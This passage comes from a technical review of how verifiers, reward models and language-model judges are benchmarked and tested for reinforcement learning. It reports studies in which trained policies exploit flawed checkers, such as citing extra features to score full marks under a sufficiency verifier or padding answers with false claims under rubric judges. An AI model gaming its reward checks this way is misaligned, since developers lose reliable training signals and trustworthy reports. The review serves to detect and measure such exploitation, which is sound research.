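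Cieślak and Łubiński also describe a way to recover *A*_own from two AUCs measured on deliberately different mixtures of the same failures:

*A*_own = (*q*₂*A*₁ − *q*₁*A*₂) / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)

For a perfect checker, mixtures with *q* at 0.2 and 0.8 give AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6, and the formula returns 1. Two checkpoints of a policy can't replace the controlled mixtures, because the checker may also rank the later policy's failures differently. An auditor who can build the mixtures already knows which answers fail *F*, so computing *A*_own directly is usually simpler.

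Reusing old failures in an audit brings back the problem that fresh answers were meant to solve. The original policy's failures worked well in the heartbeat task because a program that exceeds its memory limit does so no matter which model wrote it. But Zhou and colleagues found that strong models make different kinds of mistakes, so a verifier that still catches an early policy's reasoning errors may miss the current policy's. An audit of such a verifier needs both old failures and whatever new ones auditors can find.

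The collapse is also limited to audits that compare a checker of one condition with the full outcome. If a verifier judges correctness and the labels record correctness, no failure meets the verifier's condition, so *q* is zero and the AUC measures what it should. A final-answer checker would be vulnerable if the labels also required sound reasoning, as PRIME's stricter labels do. Rubric judges would be vulnerable if a developer compared each criterion's scores with overall success.

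Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any existing system runs the whole cycle of auditing, triggering and retraining. They retrained only small classifiers, not language models, and never used a retrained checker as the reward in further reinforcement learning. The mixture formula is exact, but how much harm retraining would do in a large system is unknown.

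## Benchmarks built to predict selection and training results

Audits during training require new answers and new labels at every stage. It takes less work to use a fixed test that imitates the intended use more closely than pooled accuracy does. Its designers can use a few verifiers or reward models for selection or training and check that the test predicts the results. Other developers then only need to run the test.

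### Accuracy checked against human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to compare a reward-model benchmark with people's ratings of policies trained with the reward models. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests preference reward models in two parts. In the first, the reward model scores 16,038 pairs of answers that 20 chatbots gave on Chatbot Arena, where users had voted for the better answer. The second has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single model, so the reward model can't rely on differences between models' styles.

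They computed 12 measures. Those based on the human votes include pairwise accuracy and how closely the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots matches the users' ranking. Those based on the checkable answers include pairwise accuracy, AUC and three summaries of best-of-*n* results: the highest accuracy for any *n* up to 32, the accuracy at 32, and the average shortfall from perfect selection.

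"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" tested which measures predict training results by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times, each time with a different popular reward model. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring answer was paired with one of the others, and DPO trained the model to prefer the top-scoring one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models without knowing which was which.

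| Reward model | Average accuracy on checkable answers | Policy's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| (Policy before training) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
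| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

The ratings have 95% intervals of about 10 points in each direction, so five of the nine reward models made no clear difference to the policy.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of these ratings, and the benchmark's overall correlation with them was 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the ratings, perhaps because a ranking averages over the individual choices that training depends on. Accuracy on the checkable answers predicted the ratings less well than accuracy on the votes, as expected, since the ratings also come from votes.

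Accuracy did better here than measures designed to imitate best-of-*n*, which complicates the case against it. But the training method favored accuracy. The DPO pairs depended only on the order of a reward model's scores, so the spread of those scores could not affect training. The policy also generated all its answers before training began, so it could not find the reward model's errors as it trained. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different things from a reward model. Malik and colleagues later found that this benchmark predicted best-of-*n* results well and PPO results poorly.

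The choice of pairs also mattered. RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy too, but its scores correlated negatively with the ratings of these nine policies.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt category, and the best of so many will look good partly by chance. A few models can also strongly affect such correlations. The correlation between the table's two columns is about 0.6, but it falls almost to zero without the most and least accurate reward models.

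Frick and colleagues suggest that a reward model's worst domain may predict training results better than its average, because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. On the human votes, giving more weight to a reward model's weakest prompt categories improved the prediction for nearly every measure, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. The five checkable subjects don't show this pattern. With the subjects on a common scale, the correlation with the ratings is about 0.55 for a reward model's average and 0.3 for its worst subject. Nine reward models are too few to establish which predicts better.

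### Picking the best program or ranking them all

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) introduces a similar test for verifiers that judge the correctness of computer programs without running them. Each item is a programming problem with two to five candidate programs, all from the same language model. Exactly one passes every unit test. The wrong programs pass at most half of the tests in easy items and 70% to 90% in hard ones.

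The test has two measures, one for each use. The first is how often the verifier picks the correct program from the list, which is the same decision that best-of-*n* requires. The second is Kendall's τ, which compares the verifier's full ranking with the order of the programs' pass rates. Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose it because reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the answers, not only the best. The verifier compares every pair of programs, and the number of wins determines each program's rank. Then

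τ = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*)(*C* + *D*))

where *C* is the number of pairs in the right order, *D* the number in the wrong order and *T* the number tied on wins. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1.

A verifier that picks the wrong program can have a much higher Kendall's τ than one that picks the best. Suppose a verifier ranks four programs correctly except that it swaps the top two. It picks the wrong program, but five of the six pairs are in the right order, so τ is 0.67. If it instead puts the best program first and reverses the other three, it picks correctly, but only three pairs are in the right order, so τ is zero.

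Because τ depends only on the order of scores, Venkatkrishna and colleagues are mistaken in saying that it captures how well a verifier separates them, which affects learning speed. The flattened oracle that Razin and colleagues used would have a perfect τ, although its rewards on half the prompts were almost equal.

Accuracy depended heavily on which wrong programs were in the list. The strongest verifier picked the correct program from 88% of easy lists but only 67% of hard ones, where guessing would give 32%. Top-1 accuracy counts a missing verdict as wrong, while τ ignores it. One small verifier gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time on average, so its top-1 accuracy on the hard lists was below chance, but it had the best τ of any verifier its size.

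As a check, they used 21 verifiers for best-of-16 selection on 1,055 other programming problems. The success rate was 15.6% for a random pick and 26.2% for perfect selection. The verifiers' rates ranged only from 16.6% to 24.8%, so many of the differences between them could be due to chance. Of the 37 pairs of verifiers that differed significantly, top-1 accuracy ranked 95% correctly and τ ranked all of them correctly. Two existing benchmarks, RM-Bench and CodeRewardBench, ranked 92% and 78% correctly.

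This is good evidence that the test predicts selection, but it doesn't show that τ is the better measure for reinforcement learning, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't train any policies with these verifiers. They argue that training results are expensive to obtain and also depend on the policy's earlier training and on the optimizer. The only downstream evidence for τ is therefore from best-of-*n*, for which they had chosen the other measure.

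### Judges in reranking, search and revision

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured selection directly in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Their benchmark, JETTS, tests language-model judges on mathematics, programming and instruction following. Most of its datasets have correctness checks, but one uses another model's preferences.

JETTS has three tasks. In reranking, the judge chooses among ten answers to a prompt. In beam search, the judge keeps five of ten partial solutions at each step, and the model continues each of the five in two ways. In revision, the judge writes a critique and the model uses it to improve its answer, up to nine times.

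For the first two tasks, the measure is normalized helpfulness:

*h* = (*p*_judge − *p*_greedy) / (*p*_oracle − *p*_greedy)

Here *p*_judge is the success rate with the judge and *p*_oracle the rate with perfect selection. The baseline, *p*_greedy, is the success rate when the model writes one answer, always choosing the most likely next token. This baseline is stricter than the random pick used for recovery, because greedy answers are usually better than random samples. A random pick had an average helpfulness of −0.19, so a judge can choose better than chance and still do worse than a single greedy answer.

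Two judges can score similarly on a standard benchmark but differ in how much they help with reranking. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic differ by only about four points on RewardBench, but their helpfulness in reranking was 0.04 and 0.18, or roughly 19% and 31% on the recovery scale. Zhou and colleagues think RewardBench is easier than JETTS because its pairs come from different models, so a judge can often rely on style, whereas JETTS compares answers from one model.

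Judges also did better when they compared answers in pairs than when they rated each one separately. Separate ratings were so lenient that many answers tied for first place, and some judges regularly gave all ten the same high rating. But comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgments instead of 10.

Simpler methods often did as well as the judges or better. No judge reliably beat majority voting in mathematics, and most judges produced worse programming results than greedy answers did. In beam search, a 7-billion-parameter process verifier helped more than any of the ten judges, including those ten times its size. Revision never beat both reranking and the greedy answer. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that judges often praised clear but wrong answers or criticized the style of correct ones. A judge's reranking results predicted its beam search results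 well, so they recommend reranking for most purposes because it takes less computation.

### Newer benchmarks with downstream checks

In 2026, several groups compared scores on their benchmarks with downstream results, with mixed findings. Scores on PRIME, the benchmark of hard-to-judge solutions, matched training results by far the most closely, though the comparison covered only five verifiers. When Plesner and colleagues extended their tests of rubric judges to finance and law, they found no consistent relationship between a judge's F1 score and the performance of the policy trained with it. In law, the F1 scores of seven judges varied widely, but the trained policies scored within a few points of each other.

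Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a benchmark for preference reward models from pairs of generally good answers, only one of which suits the particular user. Its scores predicted best-of-*n* and PPO results better than those of earlier benchmarks, but the rank correlations were still weak, at 0.26 for best-of-*n* and 0.37 for PPO.

A test built for one use can also mislead about another. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies reward models that select training data from a pool of answers to many prompts. Its test keeps a fixed share of the pool, chosen by highest score, and measures the quality of those answers with separate labels. In one experiment, the reward model with the best within-prompt accuracy selected worse data than a model that had also learned each prompt's average rating. Subtracting the prompt averages left the within-prompt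 rankings unchanged but lowered the quality of the selected data for all eight scorers tested. These averages are useful for selecting from a pool of many prompts, unlike in best-of-*n*.

### Faults that selection scores hide

Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, make the opposite criticism, that best-of-*n* results depend on the generator and show little about how well a verifier judges steps. Results from JETTS support the point about the generator. In mathematics, judges helped more when they were larger relative to the generator, and judges about a tenth of the generator's size usually made results worse.

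The second point matters because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those for school mathematics contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad problems. Best-of-*n* gives a verifier full credit whether it picks a sound solution or a flawed one with the same correct answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained verifiers on step labels from different sources. In one automatic method, a model tried to finish the solution from each step, and the step was labeled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The ProcessBench score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error and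 the share of sound solutions in which it finds none.

| Source of the step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, public dataset | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Automatic, their own dataset | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three verifiers rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but their best-of-8 results differ by only one point, and all four verifiers scored below majority voting (66.2). More than two-thirds of the gap between the second and last rows comes from one of the seven test sets. The safer conclusion is that best-of-8 could barely distinguish verifiers whose ProcessBench scores differed widely.

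This is clearest in the first and last rows, where the best-of-8 results differ by 0.6 points. But when a solution had a correct answer and a wrong step, the first verifier found the error in 3.8% of cases and the last in 38.2%, averaged over four sets of problems.

Some process verifiers had effectively come to score final answers. In this experiment, a solution's score was the product of its step scores, so one low step score could determine the total. For several public verifiers, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Verifiers trained on automatic labels did better when only the last step's score counted, while those trained on human labels did better with the product or minimum of all step scores. A poor best-of-*n* result can therefore come from the combining rule rather than from how the verifier scores individual steps.

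Best-of-8 and ProcessBench results agree better when the verifiers differ widely in quality. Across 12 scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested, including one that scores whole solutions, the correlation between the two tests is about 0.7. It falls to about 0.3 without their own two final verifiers. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both tests.

Choosing a badly reasoned solution may do no immediate harm if a system needs only the final answer to a calculation. Faulty reasoning matters more if people will rely on it, if step scores guide a search, or if a verifier's scores serve as a training reward. PRIME gives an example of the training case. CompassVerifier-32B and GPT-OSS-120B were almost equally accurate on final answers, at 88.7% and 90.0%, but CompassVerifier caught 4.7% of solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.9%. The policies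 trained with GPT-OSS-120B were also clearly better.

This weakness is a useful predictor by itself. Across the five verifiers that Wang and colleagues compared, the share of such solutions that a verifier catches accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores for the smaller policy and 85% for the larger. Accuracy on final answers accounts for much less. The weakness also appears to be common. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process verifiers often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and attributes this partly to training data in which most steps are correct.

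### Comparing the cheap measures

All the measures below hold the policy fixed, so they can't show how it would change in response to the verifier's errors. The costs are for testing one more verifier once the answers and labels exist.

| Measure | What stays fixed | Cost | Use it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on human votes, Frick and colleagues | Answers from 20 chatbots | Two scores per pair | DPO, with nine preference reward models |
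| One good answer against three bad ones, Malik and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Four scores per prompt | Best-of-16 with preference reward models, but not PPO |
| Accuracy on answers and reasoning, Wang and colleagues | Hard-to-judge solutions from many models | One verdict per solution | PPO, with five verifiers of correctness |
| Top-1 choice from a list, Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Lists of programs, each from one model | One verdict per list | Best-of-16 in programming |
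| Kendall's τ, Venkatkrishna and colleagues | The same lists | One to ten comparisons per list | Best-of-16 in programming; no training test |
| Recovery or normalized helpfulness, Landesberg and Zhou and colleagues | Several saved answers per prompt | One rating per answer, or one comparison per pair | Measures selection directly; also tracked beam search |
| Verifier gain, Lu and colleagues | The policy's answers to a set of problems | One verdict per answer | Rejection sampling |
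| Finding the first wrong step, Zheng and colleagues | Solutions with expert step labels | One reading per solution | Best-of-8 only loosely; mainly diagnoses faults |

Building or renewing a test can take far more work than running it. If unit tests or reference answers supply the labels, a developer can sample new answers whenever the policy changes and label them automatically. Step labels are much harder to replace. For ProcessBench, three to five experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of them, mostly because the experts could not agree.

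## Testing a verifier by training a policy against it

The most direct way to test a verifier's value for reinforcement learning is to train a policy with it and measure how much the policy improves. This test covers things that a fixed test set leaves out, including the spread of the rewards and any errors the policy learns to produce. But the result also depends on factors unrelated to the verifier, such as the optimizer's settings and random variation between runs.

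### How the test works

1. Choose a starting policy, training prompts, an optimizer and a number of steps, and keep them the same for every verifier.
2. Train a copy of the policy with each verifier, using the same random seeds. If an exact oracle exists, train another copy on the oracle reward as a control. (The normalized drop ratio that Wen and colleagues use needs such a run.)
3. At regular intervals, have each policy answer problems outside the training set, and score the answers with both the training verifier and the oracle.
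4. Record the highest oracle reward, the final oracle reward, and the step at which the two rewards part.

The peak is the best result a developer could get by stopping training at the right time, and the final value is the result of training to the end. The point where the two curves diverge is harder to identify because both are noisy. Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in rubric judges, counted the curves as diverging only when the gap between the rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature that the bias favored were both large enough. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common starting step and the full range. The range was narrow for self-praise on instruction-following tasks (steps 478 to 492) but wide for output format (steps 301 to 443).

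The warning sign of exploitation is a training reward that rises while the oracle reward stalls or falls. A gap between the two rewards isn't evidence by itself, since a harsh or lenient verifier produces one from the start.

### Explanations that a program can grade exactly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* applies this test to a task with an exact oracle. Access rules determine whether an AI agent's request to use a tool is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, explains each decision in a few sentences. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer do so if any value were removed.

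The true reward, called faithfulness, is mainly an F1 score for the features that the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of one such reason that the explanation covers. The researchers made seven degraded versions of the exact verifier, which computes this reward, and trained the policy for 150 steps with each. The policy's faithfulness was 0.731 before this training.

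| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Final true score | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, ignores the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, ignores extra ones | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Checks coverage of a minimal reason, ignores extra features | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
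| Extraction noise | Misreads whether each feature is cited 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Treats some related features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Stale rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

(Two figures in a cell come from two random seeds. Selection error is the share of pairs of test explanations in which the worse one gets the higher score, with ties counting half.)

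The sufficiency verifier gave the clearest case of exploitation. In the first of its two runs, the verifier's score on new problems ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite almost every feature. One explanation from late in training named eight features, only three of which mattered. The verifier scored it 1.00, but its true score was 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the change.

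The final scores come from 96 episodes, 24 for each of four sets of rules that the policy had not seen in training. The two true scores have standard errors of 0.020 and 0.018. If we treat them as independent, the drop of 0.064 has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.12. The sample is large enough to suggest that the policy got worse, but too small to measure the drop precisely. The interval also leaves out differences between training runs, and the two control runs ended 0.067 apart, which is about the size of the drop. The comparison with the controls is stronger evidence, because both sufficiency runs ended at least 0.17 below the worse control.

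The researchers repeated the comparison in ten other setups, varying the software, the model and the numerical precision. The sufficiency verifier did worse than the exact one in all ten, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. But the gap was smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested accounts for why it was smaller.

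They also looked for a way to predict the loss without a full training run. In the original runs it roughly followed

loss ≈ β × *s* × *u*

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps in which the rewards in a group differed. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. This seems to show that optimistic errors do more harm, but in those runs the difference depends on the factor *u*. The sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise had similar selection errors and caused almost the same loss. The repeat runs support the claim better. With a setup close to the original, the sufficiency verifier lost 0.083 and 0.093 with two seeds, and the noise only 0.018 and 0.012. The fitted constants themselves did not carry over, so the formula can suggest which verifiers are risky but not how much damage they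 will do.

### Measuring overoptimization with best-of-*n*

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the term overoptimization for the pattern that Gao and colleagues found, in which the training reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turn it into a single number that requires no training. They run best-of-*n* with up to 1,024 answers per problem and fit the results with the curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-*n*. The degree of overoptimization is

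γ = ∫ |*f*(*d*) − *g*(*d*)| d*d* / ∫ *f*(*d*) d*d*

where *f* is the fitted curve for the trusted reward, *g* is the one for the scorer under test, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A γ of zero means that the curves coincide. Despite its name, γ measures the gap between the curves and not a decline. If *g* is 20% below *f* everywhere, γ is 0.2 even if both curves rise throughout.

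Kim and colleagues tested 14 scorers in mathematics, nine reward models and five process verifiers, using answer accuracy as the oracle. A scorer's γ predicted its best-of-64 results well, partly because γ is itself computed from best-of-*n* results. More informatively, γ also accounted for more than 70% of the variation in accuracy after PPO. Computing γ takes over 500,000 scored answers for each scorer, so they also looked for a test that would predict γ with less computation.

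Scores on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, which set a human solution against a wrong one from GPT-4, accounted for only about 1% to 3% of the variation in γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and step-by-step model solutions 407, so a scorer could often tell the two apart by length. Scores on tests with three correct and three wrong answers from a variety of models accounted for 84% to 94% of the variation when a scorer got credit only for ranking every correct answer above every wrong one.

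Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark purely to match γ. The test that best predicted PPO results accounted for over 83% of their variation, while one that tracked γ more closely accounted for only 74%. But each policy had PPO results for at most ten scorers, so chance could explain the difference. They also give a better reason, which is that training results depend on the algorithm and its settings, and γ can't reflect those because it is computed from best-of-*n*.

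### Judges held out from training

Most tasks have no exact oracle. *No Free Checker* proposes using a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. At each checkpoint, the panel rescores the attempts that the training verifier accepted, and the share it rejects is a measure of exploitation. The survey also proposes a summary of the whole run:

transfer = (panel's score at the end − at the start) / (training verifier's score at the end − at the start)

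If the training verifier's score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.09, only 30% of the gain transfers. The survey recommends reporting both gains, because their ratio is unstable when the training verifier's gain is small.

A ratio above 1 is not necessarily a good sign. As shown earlier, random errors multiply the verifier's average reward gain by *J*. If the panel is accurate, a verifier with a *J* of 0.7 and purely random errors would therefore have a ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A real verifier could have random and exploitable errors whose effects on the ratio roughly cancel.

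According to the survey, nobody has yet run this test on a learned robot verifier. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one on language models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak rubric judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share rejected by all three judges on a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

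| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

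A panel that applies the same rubric can't detect flaws in that rubric. The panel judges preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims.

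Panel judges may also share the training judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. They describe another experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as the oracle. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a training judge with a stronger one from another model family every 20 steps, but concedes that this comparison can't rule out the possibility that the stronger judge's errors change with the policy.

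### A reporting protocol

Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers often leave out details of the verifier or the training run. The protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose includes:

- the verifier's version and settings, along with its error rates at the start and end of training
- an oracle reward beside the training reward, with results for both the best and the final checkpoint
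- several seeds, or some other measure of the variation between runs
- more than one model family, and baselines trained with random rewards and with rewards for format alone
- test problems newer than the model, with results for each problem or category as well as the average.

The checker's settings matter because four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same correct answers written in equivalent forms. Results for individual problems matter because an average can hide losses. In one study of policies trained without reference answers, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%, yet the average success rate stayed flat or rose.

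### Cost and short pilots

Frick and colleagues call a full training run the gold standard for testing a reward model, but say it is prohibitively expensive. Small tests can take much less compute. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, each original run except the one with a language-model judge took about 75 minutes on a laptop, and the whole comparison took about 30 hours. However, these runs used a small policy and only 150 steps.

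A short pilot run can give good reason to reject a verifier, but a pilot that finds no faults doesn't show that the verifier is safe for a long run. Some faults appear almost immediately. The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every explanation full marks within a few steps, which left the policy with almost nothing to learn from. Exploitation can take much longer to appear. A 100-step pilot would have caught only two of the six cases in which a policy exploited a bias that Wang and colleagues had planted, and it would have missed the exploit that Huang and colleagues found.

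### Seeds, policies and optimizers

One run per verifier is rarely enough. In the experiment mentioned earlier where five of ten seeds collapsed, a single run would have had a 50% chance of missing the problem. At that rate, three runs would miss it 12.5% of the time and five runs about 3%. Single runs also measure smaller differences unreliably. In the repeat runs of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the loss from the outcome-only verifier was 0.019 with one seed and 0.094 with another.

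The starting policy can also hide a verifier's fault. In the same repeat runs, the sufficiency verifier did little measurable harm to Phi-3.5-mini (a loss of 0.017), but the loss was 0.087 after longer fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had made the model better at the task. A verifier that looks safe with a weak policy may therefore fail with a stronger one. Mahmoud and colleagues' results with a weak medical judge were more stable. The share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 points with each of three policies, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But all three were Qwen2.5 models, and each configuration had only one training run. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, 44 also used a Qwen model.

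A bad result may also come from the optimizer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that an earlier training recipe, with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of the gradient, was unstable. With 15% extraction noise, the true score collapsed to 0.083, compared with 0.678 under the final recipe. One run with the exact verifier also fell to 0.401 under the earlier recipe. Without that control, the noise would have seemed to cause the whole collapse. The figures for the earlier recipe come from only eight episodes each. A standard GRPO library failed differently, returning policies identical to the starting one without any warning. A control run with an exact verifier can expose both problems. Where no exact verifier exists, a strong one is the next best control, as in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

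### When there is no oracle

Verifiers are most needed on tasks whose answers are hard to check, but these are also the tasks where direct tests are hardest to run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare the probability it gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The method requires a rubric and can't be used to tell whether that rubric is good.

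Another option is to get trusted labels for a small sample. Gupta and Joshi describe several experiments in which a little trusted checking helped, though all of them used it to improve training, not to test a verifier. In one, training alternated between a flawed verifier and an exact one. Using the exact verifier every ten steps was enough that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps. In another, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

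The most useful answers to label are those the verifier accepts, because that is where exploitation appears. If experts check 100 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no mistakes, the true share of wrong answers is probably below 3%. If they check 100 at the start of training and 100 at the end, and the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 25%, the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 10 to 30 points. Samples of this size are large enough to detect serious exploitation but too small to rank two good verifiers. Distinguishing a policy that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 62% of the time, at two standard errors, takes about 4,800 labeled answers from each.
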